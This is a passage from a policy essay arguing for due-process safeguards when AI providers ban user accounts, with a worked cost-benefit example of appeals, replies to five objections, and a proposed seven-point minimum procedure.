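A hypothetical example shows how the three factors work together for personal bans. A provider bans 10,000 accounts, 300 of them wrongly, and each appeal costs $10 to review.

| | Wrongly banned | Rightly banned |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 300 | 9,700 |
| Appeals | 180 | 291 |
| Accounts restored | 144 | 15 |

Reviewing all 471 appeals costs $4,710, or about $33 for each wrongly banned user who gets an account back. That is cheap, but the reviewers also let back in 15 people who deserved their bans. Let *B* be the value of a restored account to an innocent user, and *H* the average harm that each of the 15 goes on to do. The appeals are worth their cost if:

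144*B* > $4,710 + 15*H*

If *B* is $200, the left side comes to $28,800, and the appeals are worthwhile as long as *H* is below about $1,600.

Spam easily passes this test. If each restored spammer does $50 of damage, the 15 together do $750. The true cost is probably lower, because a spammer whose appeal fails can often open another account.

For biological weapons, the same procedure could fail badly. Suppose each of the 15 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $10 billion of damage. Then *H* is $100,000, and the expected harm is $1.5 million, about 50 times what the innocent users gain. To pass the test, reviewers could wrongly restore only about one in 1,200 of the rightly banned people who appeal, compared with one in 19 in the example.

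But a reviewer can restore an account and leave the biology block in place. If this removes 99% of the danger, *H* falls to $1,000 and the total cost to $19,710, well below the $28,800 that innocent users gain. This assumes that most of them don't need help with biology, since a virologist would gain much less.

Nobody knows the real probability, and the result depends heavily on it. If it is 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in 100,000, even full restoration passes. A provider that rejects appeals because of the danger should therefore state roughly what probability it assumes.

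The appeals leave 156 of the 300 mistakes uncorrected, because 120 wrongly banned users never appeal and the reviewers reject the appeals of another 36. Applying Citron's point about software could prevent some mistakes like these. Suppose 60 of the 144 restored users are recruiters who had pasted in candidates' CVs, and retraining the classifier to recognise CVs costs $5,000. If that prevents 60 wrong bans in each of the next ten batches of 10,000, the provider pays about $8 for each ban prevented. The retraining also protects recruiters who would never have appealed.

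The provider reversed 34% of the bans that users appealed, but only 1.6% of all its bans. The parties in *Mathews* likewise cited reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The U.S. Supreme Court considered these rates relevant but not decisive.

### Objections

#### Companies are not states

A government can take away someone's income or freedom, and people cannot easily move to another government, whereas an AI provider only stops doing business with a customer. The provider has a legitimate interest in choosing its customers, and few people think a café should hold a hearing before asking a rude guest to leave. Elaborate procedures would also burden a small company far more than Google or OpenAI.

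These are good reasons not to apply constitutional law to companies. But the Court protected welfare recipients because an official's mistake could cause them serious loss, and a company's mistake can also cause serious loss. US law already requires credit card companies to follow a set procedure when a customer disputes a charge. Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue in *The Scored Society* that the due process tradition should inform safeguards for automated scoring, including meaningful opportunities to challenge a decision based on a mistaken score.

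The objection does limit what users can demand. A provider that doesn't serve a country doesn't owe people living there a hearing on whether it should. But if the provider bans someone for living there, it is making a factual claim, and the user should be able to show that the claim is false.

#### Users can go elsewhere

Welfare recipients had no other source of aid, whereas someone banned from Claude can open a ChatGPT account the same afternoon. Competition could also improve procedures without outside pressure, since a provider that often bans people by mistake should lose customers to more careful rivals.

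Being able to switch reduces the loss, and a casual user who can easily replace the service is owed less than a company that built its product on it. But switching does not bring back saved work, and it helps little if the next provider's terms are similar. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools and found that 51% required arbitration (private dispute resolution instead of a court case) and 47% barred class actions. The overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time.

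Customers have some choice, because nearly half of these tools do not require arbitration. An earlier study that Newman and Sawicki cite found arbitration clauses in 66% of the terms of other online services. But hardly anyone compares terms. Another study they cite found that only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to read them. Even a careful reader could not find out which provider bans the fewest innocent people, because providers don't publish that figure.

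*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) analysed six generative AI services and found that their terms make users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's norms, at the risk of losing their accounts. Yet users get no information about how the model works and no control over it. A user who could lose an account over text the model wrote has a particularly strong claim to a hearing.

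*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) opposes letting contracts replace due process with automated judgement, and argues that companies should not induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights. That argument is strongest for necessities such as welfare and weaker for a $20 subscription, where a provider might reply that users accepted its terms. Even then, accepting a rule against hacking does not mean accepting a ban for something else.

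#### Procedure helps attackers

Every safeguard also helps dishonest users. A week's warning gives them time to finish an attack or copy data. A notice with reasons can help them avoid detection next time, and an appeal takes little effort. Attackers may also appeal more persistently than innocent people, because losing an account hurts them more.

When delay would be dangerous, a provider can act first, but it should still offer a hearing afterward. In *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that officials may act immediately when the public is at risk and hold the hearing later, as when they seize food that is unfit to eat. A provider can do the same with an account that is sending malware. It can also keep its detection methods out of the notice and allow another appeal only if there is new evidence.

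*The Santa Clara Principles* let companies make exceptions to notice for cases such as spam, phishing and malware, if they publish those exceptions in their rules. An exception makes sense for proven spammers, but a provider could easily apply it to people it only suspects. The recruiter banned for "Cyber Abuse" would then have received no notice because of the same mistake that notice should help correct. An exception should therefore reduce the detail in a notice instead of removing the notice.

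#### Scale makes it impossible

No company could hold a hearing for each of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in six months. Even if it could, the hearings might do harm, because adding human review to an algorithm "tends to generate more, not fewer, mistakes", according to an essay in the online magazine Psyche. Hearings also cost money. In *Mathews*, the U.S. Supreme Court worried that paying for hearings for people who probably didn't deserve benefits might leave less for those who did. An AI provider might pay for hearings by raising its prices or cutting its safety research.

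But most of those users never appealed, and fewer than a hundred reviewers could have handled the appeals. The Court also said procedures should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so a provider can use a short form for free accounts and reserve calls for organisations.

The essay's warning is more serious, because it would apply even if reviewers cost nothing. In the invented example, the provider starts with 300 wrong bans. After appeals, 156 wrong bans remain and there are 15 wrong restorations, for a total of 171 mistakes. If less careful reviewers restored 60% of the innocent people who appeal and 40% of the other appellants, there would be 192 wrong bans and 116 wrong restorations, for a total of 308. This is another reason to test reviewers before relying on them. If they do badly, the provider should improve the evidence they receive or give them more time, because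 dropping appeals would leave all 300 wrong bans in place.

#### Catastrophic risks justify error

If restoring one account could help someone kill thousands of people, a provider might reasonably leave many innocent scientists without access. The provider may never learn which refusal prevented the attack, and the people saved will never know they were in danger. Because the scientists can explain exactly what they lost, a procedure that responds to complaints could put too much weight on their losses and too little on the danger.

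This is the best of the five objections, and it justifies blocking some innocent people for a long time. When there is real doubt about biological weapons, the reviewer should probably keep the biology block. But the objection doesn't justify withholding a refund, refusing to tell a vaccine researcher which rule caused the ban, or applying the same caution to suspected account sharing.

Higher stakes are also a reason to spend more on getting the decision right. If only five of the 471 appeals concern biological weapons, the provider could spend $1,000 on each, and together they would cost about as much as the other 466. The $1,000 would pay for a specialist who can call the applicant's laboratory.

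A provider that studies only one kind of mistake may also become more restrictive over time. Citron makes this argument about the US "No Fly" list, which bars suspected terrorists from flights. If a terrorist got through, officials might study the software and correct it, but they probably would not do so if it flagged a four-year-old. Some experts had proposed a board with security clearance to examine both kinds of error. Citron thought courts would probably consider such a board too expensive if they weighed the costs case by case. An AI provider can consider the long-term benefits and set one up voluntarily. Its members could read the dangerous messages that most reviewers should not see, and count both the vaccine researchers the classifier stopped and the attackers it missed.

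### A minimum procedure

What survives these objections is much less than *Goldberg* required. Users would not need lawyers, oral hearings or a chance to question witnesses, except perhaps when an organisation has a great deal to lose. The minimum for an AI provider is:

1. Tell users immediately about every block, fallback and ban, with the category of rule. For a fallback, name the model that answered.
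2. Tell anyone who loses an account which rule they allegedly broke and which messages or other facts count against them. Put this where they can read it without the account, and let them export their data unless that would be dangerous.
3. Let them send evidence to a person who took no part in the decision, has the file and the time to read it, and can restore all or part of the account. Answer with reasons by a published deadline.
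4. Hear organisations and established customers before a ban, unless waiting would be dangerous. If it would, record why and hear them as soon as possible afterwards.
5. Give licence applicants a chance to correct or add to their evidence before a refusal, and treat the withdrawal of a licence like a ban.
6. Reopen a final decision if new evidence arrives or the provider discovers a fault that may have caused it.
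7. Check a random sample of bans, including ones nobody appealed, and publish the error rate. When a mistake turns out to be common, correct the classifier and restore everyone it affected. The provider could also keep a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that followed, as *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes.
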